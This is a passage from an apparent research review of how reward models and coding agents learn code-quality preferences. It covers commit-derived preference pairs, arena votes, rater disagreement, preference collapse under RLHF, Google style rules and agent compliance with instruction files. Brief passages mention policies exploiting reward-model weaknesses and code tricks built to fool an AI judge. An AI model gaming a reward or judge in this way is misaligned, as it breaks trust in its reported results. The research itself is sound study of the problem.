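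Where the inherited code passed the earlier tests, Pan and colleagues found no measurable disadvantage. They conclude that the disadvantage comes mainly from broken behavior, not from code that is harder to maintain. The result is less certain for the new task alone, where the difference was −1.4 points (confidence interval −4.0 to +1.1), so a small disadvantage remains possible. The cases where the agent's earlier work succeeded also tend to be easier. Agents starting from the developers' code did more than twice as well on them as on the others.

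CodeThread did find a disadvantage in code that passed its tests. It used different models and tasks from SWE-Maintain, and many of SWE-Maintain's projects are small, with a median of 1,744 lines of Python. Code that passes SWE-Maintain's tests may also contain the kind of hidden difference that Patel and colleagues found.

A case from SWE-Maintain shows how expert judgment could help with such differences. An agent had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3. The library's developers had defined replacements for two outdated names once for the whole file, while the agent fixed only the places that the task used. Both versions passed the tests for this change and the next one. But code that the project added later relied on the shared definitions, and the agent's version failed 8 of 10 tests on the third task. A reviewer who had asked for shared definitions to make the code easier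 to maintain would have been right, although no one could have confirmed this with the tests available at the time.

### Code for people and code for agents

If agents do most future maintenance, a model trained on human ratings may learn to write code that suits people rather than agents. These experiments can't settle this, because none had people and agents maintain the same code. Patel and colleagues considered having people carry out the later tasks but would have needed too many developers.

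The maintainability metrics may have produced weak results because they are poor measures of quality for any reader, whether a person or an agent. Similar metrics also failed to predict how well people understood code in Scalabrino and colleagues' experiment, so the weak results don't show that people and agents need different things.

There is some evidence that coding agents' needs overlap with those of human developers. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) compared agents' work on 33 tasks, using six pairs of cleaner and messier versions of the same code. Cleaner code did not change whether the agents finished their tasks, but it reduced the agents' footprint. Pan and colleagues found that agents were more likely to benefit from their own earlier changes when the changed code was less complex than the developers' version. That analysis was exploratory and included only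 53 such successes, so the result needs repeating.

Agents and human developers could still have some different needs. An agent can read a 600-line class in seconds, so long files may be less of a problem for agents than for people. But a developer who has worked on a project for years remembers its unwritten rules, while the agents in SWE-Maintain began every task with no memory of the previous one. A comment explaining why a check exists could be essential to these agents, even if the project's own developers find it distracting. Researchers could test this by adding such comments to one of two otherwise identical versions of the code, then having both experienced team members and agents make the same change to each version.

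## What reward models and written criteria learn from these judgments

A reward model can learn only what its labels contain, so it matters who judged the code and what they could see. For *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) assembled more than 350,000 preference pairs of code and trained a family of reward models on them, aiming to reward qualities that tests don't measure. The models score code on five criteria: functional correctness, speed, memory use, security, and readability and maintainability (as one criterion).

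### Turning commits into preference pairs

Paul and colleagues inferred preference pairs for readability from commits, the changes that developers record in a project's history. If a developer changed a file to make it more readable and the project accepted the change, the new version counts as preferred and the old one as rejected.

The researchers started with commits that changed a single file in an openly licensed GitHub project. Language models proposed search terms for each criterion. The list for readability and maintainability includes "clean up", "simplify", "break up" and "dead code", along with names of code smells such as "long method" and "shotgun surgery". The researchers trained a classifier on the commits matching these terms and used it to find more. They kept a commit only if it belonged to a merged pull request, had not been reverted, and came from a project with at least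 15 stars, five contributors and ten reported issues.

Several language models then graded how much each change improved the code on the criterion, from 1 to 5, and the researchers dropped changes that had several purposes or no clear purpose. Finally, a language model wrote a programming task for each pair, worded so that a developer could plausibly have answered it with either version.

The reward models are Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, trained on the pairs using the Bradley-Terry model. About two thirds of the training examples included a written description of the one criterion the pair illustrated. The description for readability and maintainability mentions clear names, consistent formatting, modular code, and comments where necessary.

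### Does an accepted commit show that the new version is better?

A merged commit is better evidence about code quality than a crowdworker's 40-second choice between two unfamiliar programs. The developer who wrote it had usually worked with the code and thought the change worth making, and a maintainer who knew the project accepted it.

But commits come only from developers who wanted to change something. One project may merge a commit called "Simplify active_emails", which replaces the long email function with the short one. Another may merge "Break up the one-liner", which does the reverse. Both commits match the search terms and could pass every filter. If the collection contained equal numbers of each, the model would learn to score the two versions about the same. Now suppose developers are evenly split, but those who like short code rewrite other people's functions three times as often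 as those who like long code. Three quarters of the pairs would then favor the short version, and the model would learn a preference that only half of developers have.

A merge also doesn't necessarily mean that maintainers approved of every change. They accept a pull request as a whole, so they may let a tidied file through because it comes with a bug fix they need. In METR's study, maintainers sent back about a third of the human patches that their own projects had previously merged. The collection leaves out the cleanups that maintainers turned down, so it can't show how those differ from the ones they accepted.

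The grading step adds the language models' preferences to the labels. The prompt identifies the older and newer versions and includes the author's description of the change. It also includes a warning that the description may be wrong, but the models still see the author's opinion before grading, much like reviewers who can see earlier votes. Because the models' grades help decide which pairs stay in the dataset, the labels mostly cover changes that the author considered improvements and the models also rated as improvements.

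### High accuracy on one kind of pair

Paul and colleagues measure accuracy as the share of test pairs in which the preferred version gets the higher score, so guessing would be right half the time. Their largest model reached 87.6% on readability and maintainability and 94.3% on functional correctness. Part of this gap comes from the test material, since many of the correctness pairs are solutions to contest problems. On pairs from commits alone, the model reached 90.2% on readability and maintainability and 93.2% on correctness.

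The test pairs for readability and maintainability come from two sources. Of the 1,499 pairs, 1,371 went through the same process as the commits in the training data, although they come from different projects and later dates. The other 128 are fixes to Python code from an earlier benchmark, which used CodeQL, a tool that searches code for known flaws, to verify that they solved a maintainability problem. The models did far worse on these:

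| Model size (parameters) | Functional correctness | Readability and maintainability: commits | Readability and maintainability: CodeQL fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 77% | 80% | 66% |
| 1.7 billion | 83% | 82% | 55% |
| 4 billion | 90% | 87% | 62% |
| 8 billion | 92% | 88% | 61% |
| 14 billion | 93% | 90% | 61% |
| 32 billion | 94% | 90% | 59% |

Larger models did better on the commits but not on the CodeQL fixes. With only 128 pairs, the largest model's 59% has a 95% confidence interval from about 51% to 68%, so it may be hardly better than guessing.

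One explanation is that the models learned to recognize cleanup commits more than maintainable code. Another is that CodeQL finds flaws that developers don't much care about. SonarQube, another rule-based checker, matched the experts' ratings of Java classes poorly. Researchers could test these explanations by asking several developers to compare the 128 pairs without telling them which version is newer. If the developers mostly chose the fixed versions, the models would be missing a judgment that developers share.

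Even the smallest model got 80% of the commit pairs right, which is better than it did on correctness. Athene-RM-70B, an older general-purpose reward model, scored 77% without any training on this collection. Perhaps many of the differences between a cleaned-up file and the earlier version are surface features that even a weak model can detect. It would help to know how often a very simple rule, such as choosing the version with more comments, picks the newer file.

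Models judged readability better when they were also trained on other kinds of judgments. An 8-billion-parameter model trained only on readability and maintainability pairs scored 71% on that criterion, compared with 86% for a model of the same size trained on all the pairs. On the other four criteria, the specialized models scored 1 to 8 points lower than the model trained on all the pairs. Paul and colleagues take this as a sign that learning one criterion helps with the others, though the specialized models also had less training data.

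Written criteria also helped. Without them, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on readability and maintainability was about 4 points lower, at 82%. But some models that write out a grade did very badly. R3-Qwen3-14B, which grades answers against a rubric, was right on only 25% of the pairs. Guessing would get about 50%, so this result suggests that the model often gave both versions the same grade, which would count as a miss. Paul and colleagues blame the coarseness of grades written as text. A 1-to-5 rubric may be fine for telling good files from bad ones but too coarse for comparing two similar versions of one file.

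A reward must also stay accurate when training pushes a model to exploit the reward's weaknesses. On pairs of correct and incorrect programs that contained tricks for fooling a judge, the largest Themis model picked the correct program 81% to 83% of the time. That test covered only correctness, and readability may be easier to fake.

### Votes on running programs

*BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) collected votes from people who had just used the programs they were judging. On its website, a user asks for a program and two anonymous AI models each write one. The site runs both and shows the results at the same time, so that a faster model gains no advantage. The user can try out the programs, edit the code, and then vote for one program, a tie, or "both bad".

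The voters were 15 volunteers with varied programming expertise and visitors from more than 500 internet addresses. They received only free access to the models, not pay. In the five months after the site opened in February 2025, users held about 14,000 conversations with ten models, all now very old. Zhuo and colleagues kept the 4,731 votes from conversations that had at least two rounds and included running code.

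In one example, a user asks two models for a photo gallery website. The better response is hard to identify from the code, but when both versions run, one displays a neat grid of pictures and the other does worse. A vote for the better gallery is mainly a judgment of the website rather than its code. The winning code could be one 600-line function with meaningless names, and most users would have no reason to care. Voters could rate maintainability separately, but this was optional.

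Zhuo and colleagues used the votes to build BigCodeReward, a benchmark that tests how well AI judges predict what people preferred. Most judges became substantially more reliable when they received the results of running the code, such as screenshots. A screenshot doesn't show the code's names, duplication or structure, so the votes must depend a good deal on how the programs look and behave. A company could use the votes to train a model that builds better web pages, but they are weak evidence about code quality.

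The votes also can't show how much users agree, because only one person votes on each pair of programs, in their own conversation.

### How disagreement limits measurable accuracy

When people disagree, even a perfect model can't match all their labels. Suppose a benchmark contains 100 pairs of programs. On 60 of them, 90% of developers prefer the same version, and on the other 40, only 60% do. Each pair's label is the vote of one randomly chosen developer.

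A model's best strategy is to always pick the majority's favorite. On average, this matches 54 of the 60 labels on the clear pairs (90%) and 24 of the 40 on the contested ones (60%), for an accuracy of 78%. No model can average higher, however good it is at evaluating code, because the code contains no information about who cast each vote.

Suppose developers split 90/10 on clear pairs, which make up 60% of a benchmark, and 60/40 on the contested remainder. Two developers would agree on 82% of the clear pairs (0.9² + 0.1²) and 52% of the contested ones (0.6² + 0.4²), or 70% overall. A model that always picked the majority's choice would match a single developer's judgment 78% of the time, so a benchmark with 70% agreement between developers can have a ceiling of 78%. A model that scores 75% has covered 25 of the 28 points between guessing and that ceiling, though its score may look mediocre.

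Researchers can raise the best possible accuracy without improving any model or getting developers to agree more. Labeling each pair by the majority vote of three developers would raise it to 84%. Keeping single votes but dropping the 40 contested pairs would raise it to 90%.

The Themis models can reach 90% on commits, even though developers agree only weakly about readability, partly because the filters removed many unclear pairs and the labels aren't the votes of randomly chosen raters. Labels from ordinary use are harder to match. In Mittal and colleagues' data, a panel's majority matched the original developer's choice only 67% to 83% of the time, which is roughly what a very good model could achieve.

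A model can be more accurate than human agreement would suggest if the data contains clues to the answer other than readability. For example, if the newer version of a file tends to use newer features of the programming language, a model can learn to recognize the later version and become more accurate without getting better at judging readability.

### Programs, written criteria and direct training

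A company can use a rubric of written criteria instead of training on individual judgments. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of people's decisions such criteria capture, using 42 tasks in seven fields, including software, mathematics, journalism and humor. People had made these decisions for their own purposes, such as merging a pull request or accepting an answer on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers.

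For each task, they compared three models that predict the decisions:

- **Programs only:** this model uses checks that a computer can run. For pull requests, these include whether the patch applies, whether failing tests now pass and whether passing tests now fail.
- **Programs and written criteria:** this model also uses scores from a language model, which reads each item and grades it on one criterion at a time. One criterion for pull requests is that the change has a single purpose and is easy to review.
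- **Full model:** this is a language model trained directly on the items and the decisions, which can also use all the scores from the programs and criteria.

The models are nested, so each has all the information of the ones before it. If the full model predicts decisions better than the criteria do, the text contains predictive information that the criteria don't capture.

Spangher and colleagues scored the models by AUC, here the probability of ranking a random accepted item above a random rejected one, which is 0.5 for guessing. They then calculated what share of the predictable preference escapes the written criteria:

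share missed = (full model − criteria) / (full model − 0.5)

For pull requests, this is (0.692 − 0.638) / (0.692 − 0.5), or 28%. The software tasks had these scores:

| Decision | Programs | Programs and criteria | Full model | Share missed (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull request merged | 0.550 | 0.638 | 0.692 | 28% |
| Stack Overflow answer accepted | 0.639 | 0.733 | 0.764 | 12% |
| Stack Overflow bounty awarded | 0.739 | 0.787 | 0.811 | 8% |
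| Stack Overflow answer votes | 0.638 | 0.710 | 0.728 | 8% |
| Match with a contest's official approach | 0.743 | 0.734 | 0.737 | None |

A bounty is a reward that a user offers for a good answer. The contest task differs from the others because its labels record how closely a solution resembles the official one, not whether a person accepted or rejected it. For the other four tasks, the share that written criteria miss runs from 8% to 28%, the range that Spangher and colleagues report for software. So people's decisions about code contain a shared pattern that a model can learn, and written criteria capture most of it.

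The criteria might fall short because nobody had thought of the right ones. Spangher and colleagues therefore searched for criteria in several rounds and estimated how much the undiscovered ones would improve AUC, with a method ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. The estimate is the latest improvement in AUC multiplied by μ/(1 − μ), where μ is the share of the last round's proposals that were new.

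For accepted answers, the search improved the AUC by only 0.0036, and 68.5% of the last proposals were new. The undiscovered criteria would then add about 0.0036 × 0.685/0.315, or 0.008, much less than the gap of 0.031. For bounties, the search added 0.024 and the undiscovered criteria would add an estimated 0.025, while the whole gap in the table is only 0.024. The search and the table used different data, so these figures aren't directly comparable, but better criteria might close most or all of the bounty gap.

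### What decides a merge

The 28% for pull requests is the least certain of these figures. The full model for this task used a different base model from the others and read only the first 512 tokens (pieces of words or code) of each item, although more than half of the changes are longer than that. Spangher and colleagues call the result provisional and say in their appendix that they exclude it from the results they quote, yet no other software task produces a figure of 28%. The gap could be larger or smaller with a model that reads whole changes. Without this task, the highest share for software is 12%.

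Whether a pull request is merged also depends heavily on the project. Some projects accept nearly all contributions, while others reject most of them. In the study's collection of 44,751 pull requests from 594 projects, each project's usual merge rate predicted the outcome with an AUC of 0.706, compared with only 0.632 for the programs and written criteria together. An early version of the directly trained model scored 0.749 when the training and test data came from the same projects. Spangher and colleagues retracted that analysis, and a retrained version scored only 0.584 on projects outside its training data. A reward model trained on merges without separating the projects could easily end up rewarding code for looking as if it came from a lenient project.

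Within projects, the written criteria still predicted merges better than chance, with an AUC of 0.577. The most useful criteria concerned whether the change came with tests, whether those tests matched the changed code, and whether the change handled dependencies on other software cleanly. The signal is weak, but it suggests that maintainers of different projects share some standards.

Many of the strongest predictors have little to do with code design. The top three written criteria for merging are a message that explains what changed and why, a well-structured description with links to the relevant issues, and a change with a single purpose. A model rewarded for meeting these criteria would write pull requests that are easier to review, but its functions and classes might be no better.

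Tests were little help in predicting merges, mostly because so few pull requests failed them. Only 1.8% broke a test that had previously passed. Even if maintainers had rejected all of those, this check alone could not have raised the AUC above 0.558.

The records also contain errors and titles that hint at the outcome. Spangher and colleagues found 66 pull requests that counted as rejected although a bot had merged them. Others had "do not merge" in the title, and projects accepted only 7% of these, compared with 86% overall. A model can learn to predict rejection from such a title without reading any code. The researchers corrected these cases, but they acknowledge that a merge reflects the maintainers' priorities and timing as well as the patch. Maintainers also know who wrote the patch and may be more willing to accept work from a trusted colleague.

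### What escapes the written criteria

Spangher and colleagues are interested in tacit knowledge, which people have but can't easily put into words. For example, an experienced maintainer might sense that a design will cause trouble without being able to say why. Their full model could predict things that their criteria could not, but they state that they have not shown this gap to be tacit knowledge. They tested several other explanations, such as weak AI judges, poorly worded criteria and bad ways of combining the scores, but none closed the gap.

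Factors unrelated to quality may still account for part of the gap. On Stack Overflow, an early answer has more time to collect votes and may be accepted before a better one arrives. The study's most relevant test of this used the sister site for mathematics, where the full model predicted accepted answers with an AUC of 0.644 and the criteria with 0.632. After the researchers removed the influence of 36 variables, including an answer's position and the number of competing answers, the full model's AUC fell to 0.579. They consider this correction too strict, because it also removes real quality that correlates with those variables. But they didn't apply it to any of the software tasks, so nobody knows how much of the software gap would remain.

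The criteria may also have been worse than those an expert could write. They came from language models and a collection of 53,413 criteria found in online rubrics, professional guidance and community rules. No software expert wrote a rubric for the study. General criteria like these can't cover the conventions of a particular project. For example, the developers of the scheduling library in SWE-Maintain could have stated their preference for shared definitions in one sentence of a rubric, and a model grading by it might have caught the agent's mistake.

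Choosing answers by written criteria alone seems to lose something. In one experiment, Spangher and colleagues had the criteria model and the full model rank the same pools of mostly AI-written answers. The full model's top answer landed on average at the 70th percentile of the criteria model's ranking, while the criteria model's top answer landed only at the 60th percentile of the full model's. So answers that the full model ranks highly tend to meet the written criteria too, but answers that meet the criteria are less likely to have the other qualities the full model rewards. No person judged these answers, so the experiment doesn't show which model's choices were better. On real answers and other human-written texts, the full model's top choice matched people's choice more often than the criteria model's did in 13 of 16 tasks.

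Some of the preferences a rubric leaves out are not worth learning. A model trained directly on merges may pick up a maintainer's feel for good design, but also the maintainer's trust in familiar authors or dislike of code that looks AI-generated. People can read a rubric and remove a criterion they consider unfair, which is much harder to do with the parameters of a reward model.

An experiment within a single project could help separate the two. Its maintainers would write a rubric, and a language model would use it to grade past pull requests with the authors' names removed. A second model would learn directly from the project's past decisions. Several maintainers would then independently judge the pull requests on which the models disagreed, also without knowing who wrote them. If they mostly sided with the second model, it would have learned something about good code that the maintainers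 had not written down.

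## Whose taste a model learns when developers disagree

The maintainers of one project may have similar enough taste for a model to learn it from their decisions. But training data often combines the judgments of people who have never worked together. Where they disagree, the standard training method can make a model favor the majority's preference almost every time, even when the majority is modest.

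### From 60% of the raters to 98% of the code

Suppose 60% of raters prefer style A, such as the long email function, and 40% prefer style B, the short one. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two solutions' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first. The odds here are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so a perfectly fitted reward model scores style A higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. This gap still accurately summarizes the raters' opinions, because the Bradley-Terry formula converts it back to 60%.

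The distortion arises when reinforcement learning uses these scores to train the model that writes the code. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the usual objective, which training makes as large as possible:

average reward − β × departure from the starting model

The reward is the reward model's score. The departure, known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's mix of outputs differs from its mix before this training, and is 0 if the two are the same. A larger penalty weight β discourages change more strongly. Without a penalty, training could push the model toward outputs that score well only because of errors in the reward model.

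Say that the model began by writing both styles equally often. If p is the share of style A after training, the objective is highest when

p / (1 − p) = e^(0.41/β)

With a weight of 1, the right-hand side is 1.5, so the model writes style A 60% of the time. With a weight of 0.1, it is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, and the model writes style A about 98% of the time. At the lower weight, moving from 60% to 98% is worthwhile because it raises the average reward by about 0.16 and the penalty by only 0.06.

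Xiao and colleagues show that, with no penalty, even a 51-to-49 split leads the model to write the majority's choice every time, which they call preference collapse. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that this collapse disproportionately harms groups that are underrepresented in the preference data.

The result also depends on how the model wrote before training. If it used style A only 20% of the time, a weight of 1 would raise that to just 27%, far below the raters' 60%, because a high weight keeps the model close to its original style. A low weight of 0.1 would exaggerate the majority's taste, raising the share to about 94%.

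Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the penalty with a bonus for variety, which in theory makes the model's mix match the raters' from any starting point. This reduced the mismatch by 29% and 41% on two small, now very old models.

But matching the mix of developers' preferences is a questionable goal for a coding tool. If the model has no information about who is asking, writing style A every time gives 60% of developers the style they prefer. Choosing it at random 60% of the time gives only 52% their preferred style (0.6² + 0.4²) and mixes both styles within the same project. Collapse harms the minority mainly because the model lacks information about who wants which style, and adding variety doesn't supply it.

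### When raters imagine different projects

Even the reward model's ranking can go wrong if raters assume different things about the code. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) reports that a developer accepted ugly code because it wasn't part of the release. Someone who assumed the code would ship might have rejected it. Whether the code will ship is an example of what Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call hidden context, which is information that influences the raters but isn't given to the reward model.

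When raters disagree, a Bradley-Terry reward model provably ranks the options by their Borda count, a voting rule. An option's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another option, averaged over all the other options. The proof assumes unlimited ratings and equally frequent comparisons between all pairs.

This can produce surprising results. Take the online shop's payment feature and add a third design, a plug-in system that loads payment methods from configuration files. Suppose that 60% of raters imagine a small shop. They rank the plain function first, the interface second and the plug-in system last. The other 40% imagine a growing platform and rank the interface first, the plug-in system second and the function last. The table shows how many raters prefer each design to the others:

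| Design | Over the function | Over the interface | Over the plug-in system | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain function | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Interface | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Plug-in system | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most raters prefer the function in each of its two comparisons, but the reward model ranks the interface first. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these numbers puts the interface about 0.31 points ahead of the function, which predicts that 58% of raters prefer the interface, when only 40% do. With a penalty weight of 0.1, a model that starts out equally likely to write each design would, after training, write the interface about 95% of the time. If the data had contained only the function and the interface, the reward model would have ranked the function first. It ranks the interface first because the data also include a third design, which no rater prefers to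 the interface.

The raters didn't need a compromise, because a reward model could have learned to favor the function for small shops and the interface for growing platforms if the task had described the shop. The result is still defensible, since the interface is the only design that nobody ranks last.

The Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If the small-shop group falsely reported preferring the plug-in system to the interface, the interface's count would fall to 40%, the plug-in system's would rise to 50%, and the function would win with 60%. Crowdworkers paid by the hour may not care which design wins, but a company that contributed its own developers' ratings might.

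Comparisons also don't record how much each choice matters to a rater. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. A model trained on the users' votes gives less information about the grants, although the few students who need them lose far more than the others gain. Code comments could have the same problem. Four raters in five may know a codebase well and find its comments slightly distracting, while the fifth is new and loses an hour without them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the option with the highest average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are.

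### Who supplies the judgments

Because small majorities can have such large effects, it matters who the raters are. OpenAI's stated aim of mirroring human style in codex-1 leaves open which humans. The studies described so far used, or could supply, judgments from very different groups:

| Source of judgments | Example | Whose taste may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 120 at the University of Virginia | Working developers |
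| Paid crowdworkers | 73 who passed a short test before rating Python pairs | People who will maintain the code |
| Maintainers of popular projects | Four, from three Python projects, who reviewed patches for METR | Company teams and small projects |
| Authors of public commits | Developers whose accepted cleanups became Themis pairs | Developers who saw no need for a cleanup |
| Users of a free website | Visitors who voted on running programs in BigCodeArena | People who read the code |
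| Other AI models | Models that graded the Themis commits | Anyone who disagrees with the models |

Hiring better raters would improve some of these sources more than others. A freelancer hired through an online platform can be an excellent programmer and still know nothing about the project the code belongs to.

When models grade code for other models, their own preferences can pass into the next generation without any developer having chosen them.

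### What models write by default

A model's default style is how it writes when nobody asks for a particular style. *Lean Census* (2026) measured this in mathematics written in Lean, a proof-checking language, by comparing four AI-generated libraries with three human-written ones. All four fell outside the human range on several measures. They had longer proofs and more inline claims, which are intermediate results stated inside one proof, where other proofs can't use them. They also had more private declarations and fewer instances, which let Lean apply general theorems about a structure to specific examples of it, such as the integers. The AI libraries therefore contained less that other code could build on.

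*Lean Census* counts a library as human-written if people review every contribution, even if AI drafted some of it. The AI-generated libraries had little human review. Part of the difference between the two groups may therefore come from human review rather than from who wrote the code.

Poor reuse is a problem in ordinary software as well. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2026) examined whole projects generated with the AI code editor Cursor and found that duplication was the most common design problem, accounting for 28.4% of those detected by the CodeScene tool. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports that duplication has risen by 81% and reuse has fallen by 70%, while code that catches errors without examining their cause has risen by 47%. The last figure fits the CodeThread experiments, in which changes to error handling helped predict later failures.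 But LeadDev's figures are trends across codebases, and tools were not the only thing developers changed in those years.

Agents also add mocks, which stand in for real components in a test, more often than other authors do. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Hora and Robbes in which agents added mocks in 36% of the commits that touched tests, compared with 26% for other authors. Whether that is too many is partly a matter of taste. Mocks make tests faster and easier to isolate, but a test with a mock can pass while the real component fails.

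The evidence on architecture is mixed. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites research in which more capable models tended to write more bloated and tightly coupled code, even with detailed prompts. It also cites Larsen and Moghaddam, who found no change in the number of architectural smells after Java projects adopted agents. Some of the models' defaults suit human readers. In *Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?* (2026), a pilot study of C++, models reliably removed patterns known to confuse people.

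Counts from automatic checkers need careful interpretation because they depend heavily on the choice of rules. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) reports that 89.3% of the problems AI-authored commits introduced in more than 6,000 repositories were code smells. That share depends as much on what the checkers look for as on AI. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), a comparison of human and AI code, a single Python rule about using names that begin with an underscore produced 202,259 warnings, nearly half of one large group of defects.

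Developers' complaints overlap with these measurements. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 31.4% of 137 practitioners named excessive unused code among their main problems with AI-assisted development. One described inconsistent architectural patterns and excessive coupling that the team had to refactor. Reviewers surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said that AI-written pull requests miss project-specific constraints, and 26.6% of their answers mentioned large scope or volume. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026) sorted 1,154 developer posts into 15 themes, including declining quality. The posts were selected for being about "AI slop", so they can't show how common such opinions are.

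Complaints about the size of AI pull requests may come from a few extreme cases. According to *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, the median unwanted AI pull request had one commit and two changed files, the same as in a collection of 166,884 pull requests from before AI coding tools. Only the averages were higher for the unwanted AI pull requests, at 9.45 commits compared with 4.47, and 15 files compared with about 12.

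Only some of this is disagreement about taste. Few developers would defend unused code, so a model that writes it fails to meet a standard nearly everyone shares. But developers do disagree about mocks and layers of abstraction, so a model's default on these favors one group over another.

### Google's rules

Google's engineers can write consistent code without first agreeing about taste because each programming language has a style guide whose rules are mandatory. *Style Guides and Rules*, Schwartz's chapter in a book about engineering at Google, describes more than 30,000 engineers who share over two billion lines of code and submit about 60,000 changes a day.

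Some rules prevent errors. Google's Python guide discourages `getattr`, which fetches a field by its name, partly because it makes uses of a field hard to find. The line that hid a missing email address in the earlier example would therefore be suspect at Google, though for a different reason. Other rules reflect a judgment about what readers find easy. The guide restricts one-line conditional expressions because Google considers them harder to read than full `if` statements, even though they are quicker to write.

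A third group of rules settles questions that have no clear technical answer, such as how many spaces to indent. Schwartz writes that the important thing about these rules is "the fact that we have chosen". Each language has a small group of experts, called style arbiters, who make the final decisions. Engineers don't need to share a preference on indentation, because an automatic formatter applies the rule and Google's systems reject most code that doesn't match the formatter's output.

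For the remaining rules, Google relies on certification. Every change needs approval from someone with "readability" in the language, a status that certifies knowledge of its style and best practices. An author with readability can give this approval themselves. According to Modern Descartes' *Readability*, an essay on the process, engineers earn the status by submitting their code to randomly assigned mentors until they have written enough good code. By the essay's estimate, a third to a half of Google's engineers have readability in their main language.

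As with any house style, agreement among certified reviewers would mainly show that they had learned the same rules, not that the rules improve the code. In *Measuring Engineering Productivity*, Jaspan writes that hundreds of engineers spent time on readability reviews and that some colleagues considered the process an outdated form of hazing. When Google tried to measure whether the process was worthwhile, the researchers found no measure of code quality that they trusted, so they asked engineers to rate their own code.

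The rules also leave many decisions to engineers. In 2018 some of Google's C++ experts informally estimated that tools could check about 90% of the C++ guide. The rest requires judgment. The guide says composition (building a class from other objects) is "often more appropriate" than inheritance (extending an existing class), but the engineer has to decide when. It also says names should be as descriptive as possible "within reason". Google sets no fixed limit on the size of a change, because one line repeated across hundreds of files may be easier to review than 20 complicated lines. The guides also omit some good advice, such as "don't be clever".

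Rules work best for formatting and naming conventions and least well for design, where the students in Mäntylä's experiments also agreed least. A company that trains a coding model therefore has little reason to collect expert ratings of indentation or line length, which a formatter can change to match any project's layout. Formatters can't fix design problems such as a responsibility placed in the wrong class.

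### Instructions that each project supplies

Many projects now put their rules for coding agents in files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent loads at the start of a session. If the agent follows these rules, a project can override the model's defaults without retraining it.

Voria and colleagues collected 621 versions of such files and 6,541 agent-written commits made under them. They used a language model to extract 14,902 instructions, then generated small programs to test whether the commits followed them. They could evaluate 2,053 instructions this way, or about one in seven. On average, agents complied with an instruction in 59.8% of the commits it applied to. They followed at least half of the instructions every time (the median was 100%), but never followed many of the others.

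These figures are rough. When the researchers checked 94 of their test programs by hand, only 67 correctly implemented the instruction. Of the rest, some were too strict because they treated an example in the file as a requirement, while others could count a commit as compliant without evidence. The figures can also include coincidental compliance, such as when a file asks for descriptive names that the agent would have written anyway.

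Agents follow project rules more reliably when a tool points out violations. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) tested agents on pull requests with planted violations of project rules. The agents repaired 26% to 46% of the cases on their own and 69% to 93% when given a rule checker's findings. Most of the improvement came from rules that an agent couldn't infer from the surrounding code. Agents without the checker also edited changes that were already correct. The comparison favors the checker somewhat, because agents that had it also received different instructions and, if any findings remained, a second session.

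Design is again harder to cover. Voria and colleagues cite an analysis of 2,300 instruction files in which 67.7% discussed architecture, but in their own collection, architecture made up only 2% of the instructions that seemed checkable from the code. Written guidance can still help. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* cites a study in which an architecture document made a model's code conform better to the intended design. But it also cites an experiment in which adding structural requirements to a task lowered the share of tests that agents passed by 27 percentage points on average, so an agent may follow a project's taste at the expense of correct behavior.

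Instruction files affect more than style. Voria and colleagues describe a study by Gloaguen and others in which files written by developers slightly raised agents' success at fixing reported problems, while files written by language models slightly lowered it. Both kinds of file raised costs by about 20%. Another study, by Lulla and others, associated an AGENTS.md file with a 28.6% shorter running time, so the effect on efficiency may depend on the tasks and the file.

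The difference between the two kinds of file matters because AI now also writes some of the rules. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) studied reviews of changes to instruction files. Of 446 pull requests that both people and AI had reviewed, 139 contained an instruction written by AI. In 109 of those, the AI review missed at least one substantive concern that a person then raised. People were more likely than AI to object that a rule was trivial or went too far. Without human review, a model's default could become the project's official rule.

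Developers seem willing to write down their standards. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Of those who answered the relevant question, 55% used instructions specific to their team or repository for AI reviews. Developers also found documenting unwritten knowledge for AI tools to be among the most helpful measures.

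### One style for everyone, or one for each developer

A model could predict how widely opinions differ instead of relying on written rules. Siththaranjan and colleagues built reward models that output a range of scores for each answer rather than a single score. They tested them on chatbot answers that some raters had judged for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, with no label showing which standard was used. In one version, the answers explained 89% of the variation in estimated scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined. The lower figure for the combined data showed that the raters were applying different standards.

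A coding assistant could use such a warning to decide when to ask the user a question. For example, if the scores for the plain payment function varied widely, it could ask whether the shop plans to add payment methods. But the method also counts raters' carelessness as hidden context, and asking helps only where the raters had real reasons to differ. The experiments also used old models and did not involve code.

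Learning each developer's taste seems the most direct solution, although GPT-4o failed to do so from three ratings per person. If a better model succeeded, its code would suit the person who requested it, but teammates would have to read it too. The table below gives the share of people who would get their preferred style in two imaginary companies, where 60% of all developers prefer style A. In the first, every team has the same 60/40 split. In the second, developers work in like-minded teams, where 90% of members prefer the same style.

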